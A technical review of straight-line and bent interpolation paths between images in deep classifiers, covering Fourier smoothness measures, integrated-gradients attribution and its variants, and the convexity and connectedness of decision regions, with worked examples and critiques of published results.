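The high-frequency fraction was tested on an artificial function that returned the correct label plus a ripple of a chosen frequency. On within-class paths, the fraction rose with the ripple's frequency, which shows that it can detect ripples where the label should stay constant. Between-class paths are harder to interpret, because even a perfect classifier has to change its output there.

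A single abrupt change in the classifier's output contains high frequencies. Reproducing a sudden drop as a sum of waves takes fast waves as well as slow ones, which add up on one side of the drop and cancel on the other. Their amplitudes fall only in proportion to 1/f, where f is the frequency. A classifier that switches abruptly from "cat" to "dog" and never reverses can therefore have a large high-frequency fraction.

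The transform also treats the curve as one cycle of an endlessly repeating pattern, so the last value leads straight back to the first. On a between-class path, if the source probability starts at 1 and ends at 0, this adds a jump from 0 to 1 that is not in the classifier's output. The published method does not correct for this. One remedy is to attach the curve's mirror image before applying the transform, so that the pattern starts and ends at the same value.

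The table gives calculated values for four invented curves. Each curve has 100 points, and the probabilities of the source and target classes sum to 1 at every point. The fractions include the constant term and the positive frequencies.

| Source probability | Output length | High-frequency fraction | Fraction with mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls evenly from 1 to 0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
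| Drops from 1 to 0 halfway | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Goes 1, 0, 1, 0 in equal stretches | 3 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Without mirroring, the even decline scores higher than the sudden drop, although it is as smooth as a change from 1 to 0 can be. With mirroring, the even decline's fraction falls almost to zero. Going from one drop to three changes the fraction only modestly in both columns but triples the output length. To separate sharpness from reversals, a tester should report the output length and transition width alongside any Fourier measure.

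### Which models and training methods gave smoother curves

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested six convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, which reached accuracies of 89.4% to 95.8% when trained without data augmentation. The more accurate networks had lower high-frequency fractions on within-class paths and higher fractions on between-class paths. The difference between the two kinds of path also grew as each network trained.

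Training a network on more images made within-class paths smoother and between-class paths slightly less smooth. Better data augmentation also widened this gap in smoothness. The paper compares mixup with AutoAugment and RandAugment, which alter the geometry and lighting of single images. RandAugment raised accuracy most and generally produced the largest gap, followed by AutoAugment and then mixup.

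The effect of mixup depended on its strength, which controls how evenly it tends to blend two training images. At a strength of 0.1 to 0.4, most blends are close to one of the two originals, and the gap grew or stayed about the same. Stronger mixup narrowed the gap and reduced accuracy. It could also make within-class paths less smooth than weaker mixup did, even though it trained the network on more evenly blended images.

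Self-distillation had the same effect as the other improvements. A "teacher" network with strong limits on overfitting labels the training images, and a new "student" network with the same architecture learns from those labels. The student was more accurate than its teacher, smoother within classes and slightly less smooth between them. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest that the teacher removes rapid variations that the training images are too sparse to determine, much as an engineer filters a signal before sampling it.

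The consistency of these results is the best evidence that they reflect something real about training. They fit well with the paper's explanation that better networks group each class more tightly and separate it from the others. But some of the pattern could come from misclassified end images alone. The experimenters drew pairs at random and don't mention removing misclassified images. If errors are independent, about 20% of within-class pairs have at least one misclassified end for the least accurate network, compared with 8% for the most accurate. The network often assigns different labels to the two ends of these paths, so they behave like between-class paths and raise the within-class average.

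The between-class fraction also depends on the network's confidence at the two ends of the path. A network early in training may give the source class a probability of 0.5 on the source image and 0.2 on the target image, while a trained one gives it 0.99 and 0.01. The trained network's output changes more between the ends, and the artificial jump in the Fourier transform is larger. Both effects would raise its between-class fraction even if neither curve had any reversals. Repeating the analysis with mirrored curves, on pairs that every network classifies correctly, would show how much of the trend remains.

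The ImageNet results were less uniform. The ten models were three ResNets, two vision transformers, three DeiTs (vision transformers trained with distillation) and two CoAtNets, which combine convolution with attention. Their accuracies ranged from 64.3% to 81.7%. In all ten, the gap between within-class and between-class paths widened during training. In the ResNets, between-class paths became less smooth while within-class paths stayed about the same or became slightly smoother. In the CoAtNets, both kinds became much less smooth, but between-class paths changed more.

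This may be partly because ImageNet classes tend to contain more varied images than CIFAR-10 classes, so the function may need to change more within them. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues checked this with C-scores, which estimate how typical each image is of its class. Most models had higher high-frequency fractions within classes that contained less typical images. The CoAtNets showed no clear relationship, and the researchers did not determine why.

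They describe their method as coarse. It tests the network only along chosen lines, averages over many paths and all classes, and divides frequencies into "low" and "high". They found that the exact threshold did not affect their qualitative conclusions. Many of the blends also lie off the supposed manifold of natural images. Smoothness correlated with accuracy across several kinds of change to training, but they did not test whether directly making a network smoother would improve its accuracy.

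### Results for CLIP and other recent models

A 2022 follow-up, *Models Out Of Line*, extended the comparison to models that perform unusually well on changed images. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested 66 ImageNet models, half of them variants of CLIP's vision transformers. They used pixel paths and the Fourier blends described earlier, which change either the strengths of an image's waves (the amplitudes) or their positions (the phases). Blending amplitudes leaves the objects recognisable, while blending phases destroys the outlines, so a robust classifier should keep its prediction for longer on an amplitude path than on a phase path.

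They recorded the high-frequency fraction and the "consistent distance", which is the position of the first image on the path that the model labels differently from the starting image. The consistent distance was often at least 40 on a path of 100 images. It is close to the distance covered by the source class before the first crossing, and does not count any later return to that class.

The new measures explained the robustness of the CLIP variants better than ordinary test accuracy did. But no single measure was consistently the best predictor, or even a strong one, across all the models, training methods and kinds of image change. A smooth curve on one kind of path is therefore not enough to predict that a classifier will handle fog, noise or a new set of photographs well.

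Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, measured output length on straight pixel paths between classes. They recorded the logits of three CLIP models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and divided each length by the pixel distance between the two images. The average was 0.31 for a ResNet-50 (96.0% accuracy), 0.23 for a ResNet-101 (96.9%) and 0.32 for a ViT-B/16 (98.1%), so the models rank differently by output length than by accuracy. Three models are too few to show whether the two are related, and differences in logit scale may explain some of the variation in length.

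Chang and colleagues argue that output length alone cannot distinguish a complicated function from a simple one with large outputs. A logit that rises steadily by 10 and one that rises by 5, falls by 2 and rises by 3 both have a length of 10, but only the second changes direction. Output length was also insensitive to the smoothness of the activation function in their experiment. It stayed at 0.31 or 0.32 when they replaced the ReLU activations in the ResNet-50 with progressively smoother functions.

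Blending one band of image detail at a time did reveal a change. The coarse band contains broad shapes and gradual shading, and the fine band contains sharp edges and texture. With the smoothest activations, the output length per unit of distance fell from 2.06 to 1.33 for the fine band, but only from 3.28 to 3.22 for the coarse band. An ordinary blend changes both bands at once, and the response to coarse detail hides the change in the response to fine detail. Two models with the same output length can therefore respond quite differently to coarse and fine detail.

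The ViT-B/16 was much more sensitive to coarse detail than to fine detail. Its ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity was 3.18 before any adjustment, compared with 1.59 for the ResNet-50 and 0.57 for the ResNet-101. It is unclear exactly how these numbers were computed, because the formula and the text disagree. The formula adds the blended band to the complete source image, which already contains that band, while the text describes replacing the band and leaving the rest unchanged. The two versions start from different pictures, so anyone repeating the test would need to check which one the code uses.

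These measurements cover convolutional networks, vision transformers, hybrids of the two, and CLIP models with either kind of image encoder. No one seems to have published output lengths or high-frequency fractions on straight image paths for multimodal models that answer in text. A tester could measure such a model by asking it the same multiple-choice question about every blend and recording the probability of each permitted answer.

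## Finding which pixels account for the change

The output curve shows how far the classifier's output moves from one class to the other, and at which mixes, but not which parts of the picture are responsible. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which divides a change in output among the pixels, using the same straight path as this test. Each pixel gets a number, called its attribution, and programs usually draw these numbers as a heat map.

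### Dividing the change among the pixels

For a path between two classes, a convenient output is the target logit minus the source logit:

G(x) = z_t(x) − z_s(x).

G is the margin with its sign reversed, so a positive attribution means that a pixel pushed the classifier towards the target class. If the margin falls from 8 to −4 along the path, G rises by 12, and the attributions have to account for that 12.

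A small step along the path changes pixel value i in proportion to its difference between the two images, x_{t,i} − x_{s,i}. The gradient ∂G/∂x_i gives the resulting change in G per unit of change in that value. By the chain rule, the total rate of change is the sum over all the values:

dG/dα = Σ_i (x_{t,i} − x_{s,i}) × ∂G/∂x_i.

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives

G(x_t) − G(x_s) = Σ_i A_i, where A_i = (x_{t,i} − x_{s,i}) × ∫ ∂G/∂x_i dα.

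The integral is the average gradient along the path, so each attribution is the difference in a pixel's value between the two images, multiplied by that average. The attributions add up exactly to the change in the classifier's output, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. A colour pixel has three values, and adding their attributions gives one number per pixel.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, u and v, and G = −4 + 2u + 8uv. The last term is an interaction, because the effect of changing u depends on v. The source image has u = 0 and v = 0.5, and the target image has u = 1 and v = 1, so G rises from −4 to 6. Along the straight path, u = α and v = 0.5 + 0.5α.

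- The gradient for u is 2 + 8v, which rises from 6 to 10 and averages 8. The difference in u is 1, so its attribution is 8.
- The gradient for v is 8u, which rises from 0 to 8 and averages 4. The difference in v is 0.5, so its attribution is 2.

The attributions add up to 10, the full change in G. Multiplying the differences by the gradients at a single image would have given a different total, either 14 (10 + 4) at the target image or 6 (6 + 0) at the source image.

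Completeness also holds for any part of the path. Here G reaches zero at α = 0.5, and the attributions up to that crossing are 3.5 for u and 0.5 for v. Attributing over part of the path is useful when a third class appears. If the label goes from cat to frog to dog, attributing the dog logit minus the cat logit over the whole path does not show which pixels led to the frog label. The tester can instead attribute the frog logit minus the cat logit over the part of the path from the cat photograph to the middle of the frog stretch.

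### A photograph instead of a blank baseline

Most work on integrated gradients starts the path at a blank image, called the baseline, which represents the absence of any object. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image for an object classifier. The attributions then add up to roughly the output for the photograph, so one can read them as an explanation of that photograph without mentioning the baseline.

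When the source is a real image, the explanation has to mention it. The attributions explain why the classifier favours "dog" over "cat" in the target image compared with one particular cat picture. A different cat picture would change both the pixel differences and the total to be explained. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which compares attribution methods for scientific models, counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes clear which question is being asked.

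Any pixel value that is the same in both images gets an attribution of zero, because its difference is zero. With a black baseline, dark objects therefore get little attribution. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows a picture of black jets in which the jets get almost none, although they are the objects being classified. With two photographs, the same problem occurs wherever their pixel values are similar. If a black dog's ear is in the same part of the frame as a black cat's back, the ear gets almost no attribution.

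Each attribution also combines two effects, because the source content at a pixel disappears as the target content appears. A high value where grass replaces the cat's face could mean that the classifier responded to the loss of the face or that it associates grass with dogs. Attributing each logit separately helps a little. Integrated gradients are linear in the output, so the attribution for G equals the attribution for the dog logit minus the one for the cat logit. If nearly all of a pixel's value comes from a fall in the cat logit, the loss of the face is the more likely explanation.

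Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) also used a baseline from the opposing class in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*. They cut microscope slides of tissue into patches, converted the patches into lists of features, and drew the baseline patches for a tumour slide from tumour-free slides. The output they attribute to features is the squared distance between the blend's logits and the baseline's, and they prove that the attributions add up to this distance at the slide being explained. Squaring discards direction, so a high score does not show which class a feature favoured. It also gives more weight to later steps. If the logits move in a straight line at a constant rate, the second half of the path supplies three quarters of the total. Using the difference between two logits as the output avoids both effects.

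Two unrelated photographs differ almost everywhere, which spreads the attributions over details that have little to do with either class. In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) compared a handwritten 5 with real examples of other digits. The attributions concentrated on the upper right corner of the 5, even where other strokes mattered more for telling the two digits apart. The method in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) avoids unrelated pairs by generating a version of the original image that belongs to the other class, and these pairs gave better attribution maps. But because the second image is generated, the result no longer concerns two existing photographs.

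### Errors from using too few steps

A program replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of blends. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest 20 to 300, and users commonly increase the number until the attributions sum to approximately the right total. Individual attributions can still be wrong when the total is right, because errors in different pixels can cancel.

Sotoudeh and Thakur measured how much weaker with their ExactLine algorithm. The gradient is constant within each straight segment that it finds, so one gradient per segment gives the exact integral:

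A_i = Σ_r (change in pixel value i across segment r) × (gradient at the midpoint of segment r).

They compared these exact values with the usual approximation in the same three CIFAR-10 networks, again starting from a black image. Even with enough steps for their sum to look right, the approximate attributions had average errors of 25%, 24% and 45%.

Because these paths have thousands of segments, the exact calculation needs thousands of gradients per image. An approximation with an error of 5% needed an average of 137 gradients for the smallest network and 269 for the largest, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, lowered these averages to 92 and 223. For networks that ExactLine can't handle, it is sensible to use this rule, then double the number of steps and compare the heat maps from before and after,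 both pixel by pixel and by their sums.

### Large attributions where the output is flat

Exact integration doesn't help if much of the attribution comes from parts of the path where the output hardly changes. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, examined this with 2,500 ImageNet validation images and three convolutional networks. They started each path from an all-zero baseline, used 200 steps, and attributed the logit of the labelled class. For each image they found the first α at which the logit had completed 90% of its total change, then calculated separate attributions for the parts of the path before and after that point.

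| Network | Average α at 90% of the change | Size of later attributions relative to earlier ones | Similarity of the full map to the earlier part | Similarity of the full map to the later part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Size means the Euclidean norm of the list of attributions, and similarity means the cosine between two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional. In Inception-v3, the later part of the path accounts for a tenth of the change in the logit, but its attributions are about 2.5 times as large as those from the earlier part. The finished heat map therefore looks mostly like the attributions from the later part. Even with the cut moved to 99% of the change, the later attributions were 1.57 times as large as the earlier ones for Inception-v3, 1.05 times for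 ResNet-50 and 0.76 times for VGG-19.

This is compatible with completeness because attributions can be positive or negative. If one pixel contributes +5 over some stretch and another contributes −5, the output stays flat while both attributions grow in size. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) plots an example in which the output's rate of change was close to zero from α = 0.3 onwards, while the gradient stayed large. Most of that gradient was at right angles to the path, so following the path hardly changed the output. Miglani and colleagues used logits, so softmax flattening can't be the cause in their experiments.

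These figures don't apply directly to a path between two photographs. A path from a blank image fades in a single object, which may be recognisable at a quarter of its full contrast. Between two photographs, the curve can be flat at either end or in the middle. The tester can check for the problem by plotting the change in G and the sum of all the pixels' absolute contributions at each step against α. If the sum is large where the change in G is near zero, those steps are adding attributions that cancel each other.

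### Cutting or reweighting the path

The simplest response is to keep only the attributions from before the cut, a method Miglani and colleagues call Left IG. They tested the pixel rankings by blanking out pixels from the highest-ranked down and from the lowest-ranked up, then measuring the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a more informative ranking. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 with the earlier part of the path, 0.249 with the whole path and 0.157 with the later part. The order was the same for the other two networks. Left IG discards the last 10% of the change, and the threshold is arbitrary. It also leaves out any later fall and recovery in the output. When interpolating between two photographs, cutting at 10% as well as 90% would remove a flat stretch near the source.

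Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, instead weight the gradient at every step by dF/dα, the rate at which the output F is changing there, so flat stretches contribute almost nothing. They also place more steps where the output changes quickly. They removed pixels from 5,000 ImageNet images in order of attribution and measured the area under the curve of a ResNet101's remaining confidence, where lower is better. The score was 0.181 for ordinary integrated gradients, 0.148 for Left IG and 0.108 for their method. Part of the gain came from the placement of the steps. In a separate comparison, placement alone lowered the score of ordinary integrated gradients from 0.167 to 0.146.

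The weighted attributions don't satisfy completeness. By the chain rule, they add up to ∫ (dF/dα)² dα rather than to the change in F. In the two-pixel example they add up to 105.3 instead of 10, and doubling the logits would quadruple them. The sum is wrong even though the output in this example rises along the whole path, which contradicts Walker and colleagues' statement that completeness holds as long as the output never falls.

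The weighting also causes a problem where the output falls. There dF/dα is negative, so the weighting flips the sign of every contribution, and a pixel that moved the output back towards "cat" would be counted as contributing to "dog". On curves with several crossings, the tester should use the unweighted method or at least set negative weights to zero.

If a weighting changes with α, the attributions may no longer add up to the change in output. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages attributions from many baselines along the same line, and proves that this equals a weighting that never decreases along the path. The sum falls short by the average output over those baselines minus the output at the original one. With baselines spread evenly along the path in the two-pixel example, the attributions add up to 5.67 instead of 10. The weighting also favours late steps, where Miglani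 and colleagues found the flat stretches.

### Changing the path

Kapishnikov and colleagues keep both end images but change the path between them. At each step, their method, Guided IG, moves only the pixels whose gradients are smallest in absolute value, typically the lowest 10% of those that haven't yet reached their final values. It moves pixels with large gradients later, since their gradients may have shrunk by then. Completeness still holds, because the chain rule works along any path.

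The intermediate images now mix pixels that have reached the target with pixels that still show the source. The attributions from this path account for the total change between the photographs, but not for the curve the tester recorded on the straight path. This path is also longer, by a factor of up to the square root of the number of pixel values (about 388 for a 224×224 colour image). It is slower to compute because each step depends on the gradient at the previous one, so the steps can't run in parallel.

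Letting the path leave the straight line can make the heat map worse. On retinal photographs from diabetic patients, Kapishnikov and colleagues scored how well the attributions matched areas people had marked. Unconstrained Guided IG scored 0.619, compared with 0.833 for the straight path. Forcing its path through 20 evenly spaced points on the straight line raised the score to 0.863. On ImageNet, unconstrained Guided IG did best, scoring 0.712 for an Inception network, compared with 0.655 for the straight path.

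IG², Zhuo and Ge's method, also changes one of the end images. It starts from the photograph being explained and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to bring the network's internal representation closer to that of a photograph from another class. The second photograph only sets the direction, and the path ends at a synthetic image. On ImageNet, the attributions matched marked objects better than those from straight paths to real images, scoring 0.805 against 0.666. In a test that removed the highest-ranked pixels, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.115 and 0.116. The attributions add up to the difference in output between the photograph and the synthetic image, so the method no longer compares two real pictures.

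Salek and Enguehard choose a route that avoids large gradients, and argue that a good method should leave no cancellation between positive and negative attributions. They require the absolute attributions to add up to the absolute change in output, so every nonzero attribution must have the same sign. For some functions no route can achieve this, although they say theirs always does. If G = u − v and both pixels go from 0 to 1, every path gives u an attribution of 1 and v an attribution of −1, while G has the same value at both ends. Between two photographs, some pixels may well favour the source class while others favour the target, and a heat map should show both.

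Several recent methods take the path through a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic. *FRInGe* (2026) points out that the explanation from one of these methods depends on the generator as well as the classifier. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) tested whether the curved paths help. They ran two image generators backwards to turn each photograph into a noise image, then compared each generator's path between the photograph and the noise image with a straight line between the same two images. They made 48 comparisons per generator, using three collections of photographs, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and nine measures of quality.

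With a diffusion model, the straight line was significantly better than the curved route in 33 comparisons and significantly worse in 3. With a second generator, whose routes are straighter to begin with, the straight line was better in 10 comparisons and the curved route in 13, with no detectable difference in the other 25. So curving the path brought no consistent benefit. Averaging over 16 random noise baselines was better than averaging over 16 routes from one baseline in 40 of 48 comparisons. All these paths start from noise, so the experiment doesn't show which route is best between two photographs.

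### The same total, divided differently

The two-pixel example shows how much the division can depend on the route. Changing u first raises G from −4 to 2, and changing v then raises it to 6. If v changes first, G stays at −4, and changing u then raises it to 6.

| How the change is divided | Attribution of u | Attribution of v | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| u changes first, then v | 6 | 4 | 10 |
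| v changes first, then u | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Straight path, each step shared by squared gradient | 7.8 | 2.2 | 10 |

The method in the last row keeps the straight path and changes only the rule for dividing each step's change in output among the pixels. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of such rules. Their weights add up to 1 at every step, so the attributions always have the correct sum. Completeness is therefore not enough to identify the right path, or even the right rule for a given path.

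Kavak and Wachinger show that attributions differ between paths only because of interactions between pixels. If G were a sum of separate functions of each pixel, every path would give the same attributions. When pixels interact, changing the path can redistribute attribution among them but can't change the total. Image classifiers depend heavily on combinations of pixels, such as edges and textures, so the choice of path can change the attributions substantially.

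The main argument for the straight path is symmetry. If swapping two pixels never changes the output, and they have equal values in the source and equal values in the target, they should get equal attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight path guarantees this for every function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give other sets of conditions that do identify the method uniquely. These results support using the straight path as a convention, but they have little bearing on two photographs, where hardly any pixels are interchangeable in this sense.

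Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two values, one going from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. On the straight path, the first value is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit. Changing the values one at a time and averaging over the two possible orders gives each value half the credit. The researchers call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

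A tester can measure how much this matters for one region of the picture with four runs of the classifier and no gradients. The tester copies the region from the target photograph into the source and records the rise in G, then copies the source's version of the region into the target and records the fall. For u in the example, the rise is 6 and the fall is 10, so 4 of the 10 points depend on whether v has already changed. The pasted pictures have unnatural edges, which can affect the output, but if the two numbers are far apart, a single attribution for that region depends mostly on the chosen path.

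## What a straight path shows about decision regions

Suppose a classifier labels two photographs "cat" but labels a blend of them "fox". The straight path between the photographs then shows that the cat region is not convex, but the region could still be a single connected piece.

In a letter drawn with a thick pen, a straight line between two inked points can cross a gap whether the letter is one piece or two. A line between the two tips of a C leaves the ink, and so does a line across the hole of an O, although each letter is one piece. A line from the dot of an i to its stem also leaves the ink, and the i is two pieces. All three lines pass from ink to a gap and back to ink, so this pattern does not show how many pieces the letter has.

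A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. It is connected if a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points. It is simply connected if, in addition, every closed loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it. The letter C is simply connected, the letter O is connected but not simply connected, and the letter i is not connected.

### Why linear logits give convex regions

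A linear classifier has logits Wx + b. Let m_k(x) = z_s(x) − z_k(x) be the lead of class s over another class k. Each lead is a linear function plus a constant, so for any two images x_1 and x_2,

m_k((1 − α)x_1 + αx_2) = (1 − α)m_k(x_1) + αm_k(x_2).

If the classifier labels both images s, every lead is positive at both ends. The weights 1 − α and α are never negative and sum to 1, so every lead is also positive at every blend. The line between the two images therefore stays in the region for s, so that region is convex.

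Each class of a linear classifier therefore has at most one interval on any line, because if the classifier predicts a class at two points, it predicts that class everywhere between them. With ten classes, a line can have at most ten intervals and nine crossings. If a class has two separate intervals, its region isn't convex and the logits aren't linear. Finding only one interval per class doesn't show that the logits are linear, because a very nonlinear network can easily produce the same result on a particular line.

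The proof also applies to the last hidden layer of a deep network, since a single linear step usually turns that layer's values into logits. Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, tested straight lines between 25 pairs of same-class images on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The predicted class stayed the same along all 25 lines when they interpolated last-layer values, and along 19 when they interpolated pixels. The proof guarantees the last-layer result whenever the network classifies both images correctly, so that result reveals little about this particular network. There is no such guarantee for pixel interpolation.

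### How often straight paths stay in the class

Because Gu and Borovykh tested so few pairs, the 95% interval for their result of 19 out of 25 is about 57% to 89%. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested far more lines by joining every pair of correctly classified ship images in the test set, and 89% of the lines stayed in the ship region. Their network had only two classes, and a network with more classes has more regions that a line could cross into.

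Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, tested a ResNet, a GoogLeNet and a VGG-19 on ImageNet. A random blend of two images with the same predicted label kept that label about 80% of the time. This is a share of blends, so it doesn't give the share of lines that stay inside the class for their whole length. If a fifth of all blends fall outside the class, at least a fifth of the lines must leave it, and all of them could if each spent a fifth of its length outside. The 2017 preprint, *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, says that straight paths between validation images "overwhelmingly" belong to the class's region, but that doesn't follow from the 80% figure.

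*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) scores convexity in hidden layers. For each pair of inputs with the same predicted class, the method places ten evenly spaced points on the line between their hidden values and runs the rest of the network on each one. The score is the average share of points that keep the class. A score of 0.9 could mean that all ten points on one line in ten fall outside the class, or that one point on every line does. The ten points could also miss a short stretch of a line that lies outside the class.

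Blending more than two images gives a stricter test of convexity, because a convex region contains every blend of its members. Fawzi and colleagues blended up to eight images and found that the chance of staying in the class fell steadily as the number of images grew, and blends of five or more usually fell outside it. Low contrast may be part of the reason, since an equally weighted average of five unrelated photographs has only about 45% of the contrast of one photograph. Even so, the regions are not convex, because a convex region would include the low-contrast blends too.

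### Joining images with chains and bent paths

A chain of straight lines can connect two images within a class region even when the direct line between them leaves it. If the lines from ship A to ship B and from B to ship C both stay in the class, then A and C are connected through B. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary recorded which pairs of ships had a direct line inside the ship region. The least-connected ship had such lines to 220 others, and chains of them joined every pair. As far as sampling along the lines can show, all of these ships therefore lie in one connected piece of the region.

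Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also conclude that the ship region is star-shaped, but this doesn't follow. A region is star-shaped if it has at least one point from which a straight line to every other point stays inside the region. The letter X has such a point at its centre, but the letter Z has none, even though its three straight strokes are connected. To support the claim, they would need at least one image whose straight lines to all the other ships stay inside the region, and even that would only cover the ships they tested.

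Fawzi and colleagues instead looked for a bent path between each pair of images, using CaffeNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet. Their method has three steps:

1. Take the midpoint of the two images. If the network gives it another label, make the smallest change that restores the class.
2. Join this midpoint to both images with straight lines, and classify closely spaced blends along them.
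3. If any blend has the wrong label, treat each half as a new pair and repeat.

The spacing between blends was about a ten-thousandth of the distance between the two original images. The researchers tried 1,000 pairs in each of three settings. Each pair had a validation image at one end. Depending on the setting, the other end was a second image with the same predicted label, an image of another class with a small adversarial change that gave it that label, or random noise changed in the same way. The method found a path every time. Three other networks gave similar results.

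The paths were only 1.0001 times as long as the straight line on average, with about ten anchor points, the places where a path can bend. This limits how far they can stray. If a path is 1 + ε times as long as the straight line, and the line has length L, then no point on the path can be farther from the line than

(L/2)√((1 + ε)² − 1).

For ε = 0.0001, this is 0.7% of L. If the two photographs have a root-mean-square difference of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, a path with the average excess length differs from the straight blend by at most about half a grey level per pixel value, so the images along the two paths would look the same.

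Such small repairs probably work because, as in adversarial attacks, a nearly invisible change can often move an image across a boundary. This would also explain why the method could connect a photograph of a puma to altered noise. Connectedness is therefore not a sign that the network has grouped images sensibly.

The evidence for connectedness is strong on average but weak for any one class. With no failures in 1,000 random pairs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If a separate piece held a share q of the images in every class, exactly one image of a random pair would lie in that piece with probability 2q(1 − q), so q could be at most about 0.15%. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the sample contains only about one pair per class. The test could easily have missed a few classes with badly divided regions, as well as pieces that contain no photographs.

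Fawzi and colleagues state that their sampling gives no formal certificate, because the label could change between two neighbouring blends. For piecewise-linear networks such as VGG-19, running Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine on each straight segment of the bent path could largely settle whether the label changes between blends, but it would take a lot of computation.

*On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) describes a theorem that guarantees connected decision regions for some networks. The theorem requires activation functions that are continuous, always increasing and able to produce every real number. Leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero) meets these conditions, but ordinary ReLU does not. The final linear step gives each class a convex region, and an activation of this kind can bend that region but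 can't split it.

The theorem also requires that no layer have more values than the image. In a wider layer, the images occupy only a lower-dimensional surface in the layer's space, and if that surface is curved, a convex region can intersect it in several separate places. The first layer of a standard ResNet-50 turns 150,528 pixel values into 802,816, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Loss barriers between images of the same class

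Vrabel and colleagues tracked the cross-entropy loss of the correct class, rather than the predicted label, along each line. A rise in loss between two images is called a barrier. The adversarial images come from another class and have been changed slightly so that the network assigns them to the class of the real image. The version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, gives these figures for GoogLeNet, with 5,000 pairs of each kind.

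| Pair | Mean peak loss | Median peak loss | Mean rise above the worse end | Median rise above the worse end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two real images of one class | 2.27 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| A real image and an adversarial image | 5.82 | 5.99 | 5.19 | 5.30 |

A loss of 2.27 corresponds to a probability of about 0.10 for the correct class, and a loss of 1.79 to about 0.17. These peaks don't show how many lines left the correct class's decision region. A class with a probability of 0.17 can still be the top prediction if the remaining probability is spread over hundreds of other classes. Only a loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, guarantees that the classifier predicts the correct class, because that class then has more than half of the total probability.

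The peak loss also exaggerates the effect of blending, because much of that loss is already present in the original images. Subtracting the mean rise from the mean peak gives a mean loss of 1.27 for the worse of the two originals, which corresponds to a probability of 0.28. The rise above the worse original's loss is a better measure. If the logits are linear, a class's probability never falls and then recovers along a line, so the loss can't exceed the higher of its values at the two ends. Any rise above that value therefore shows that the logits are nonlinear, which a high peak alone does not show.

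For individual examples, Vrabel and colleagues also built a detour around the barrier. They took two images that the network classified almost perfectly, found the blend with the highest loss, and adjusted that blend's pixels to lower its loss. They allowed only changes at right angles to the original line, so the blend couldn't move back towards either image. Extra penalties kept the changes small and smooth. In their main example, no pixel changed by more than a few percent of the image's maximum value, and the new blend looked almost identical to the old one.

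Joining the adjusted blend to both photographs gave a path of two straight segments with a loss below 0.001 at every sampled point. The correct class therefore had a probability of at least 0.999 at those points, which is a stronger result than just keeping the same label. The researchers found similar detours in a vision transformer and in three smaller CIFAR-10 networks. With more heavily regularised transformers, even the best validation images had losses of about 0.05, and connecting them typically took three or more segments. The researchers report finding a path for every example they tried, but the 5,000-pair comparison measured only the direct straight lines.

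Because the barriers to adversarial images were much higher, Vrabel and colleagues used this difference to detect attacks. They blended each suspect image with a reference image of its predicted class and trained a second classifier on the resulting loss curves. On CIFAR-10, this detector was right 93.7% of the time for the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong method that searches for a small change, but only 69.8% of the time for a simple one-step attack. They didn't test it against an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to lower the barrier.

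### The percolation conjecture

Vrabel and colleagues suggest that connectedness may come mostly from the number of dimensions. They use percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled cells form paths across a grid. On a flat grid of squares, each cell has four neighbours. If one cell in ten has a given label, a cell with that label has only 0.4 matching neighbours on average, so the clusters stay small. About 59% of the cells would need the label for a cluster to spread without limit. In a grid with 3,072 dimensions, each cell has 6,144 neighbours, and about 614 of them would match, so almost any two matching cells would have a path between them.

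Applying this to a network means dividing the input space into cubes so small that the output barely changes within each one, and labeling each cube by its output. The conjecture is that if two inputs are chosen independently of a network's random weights and have similar outputs, there is almost always a path between them on which the output stays similar. The chance that no such path exists should shrink exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

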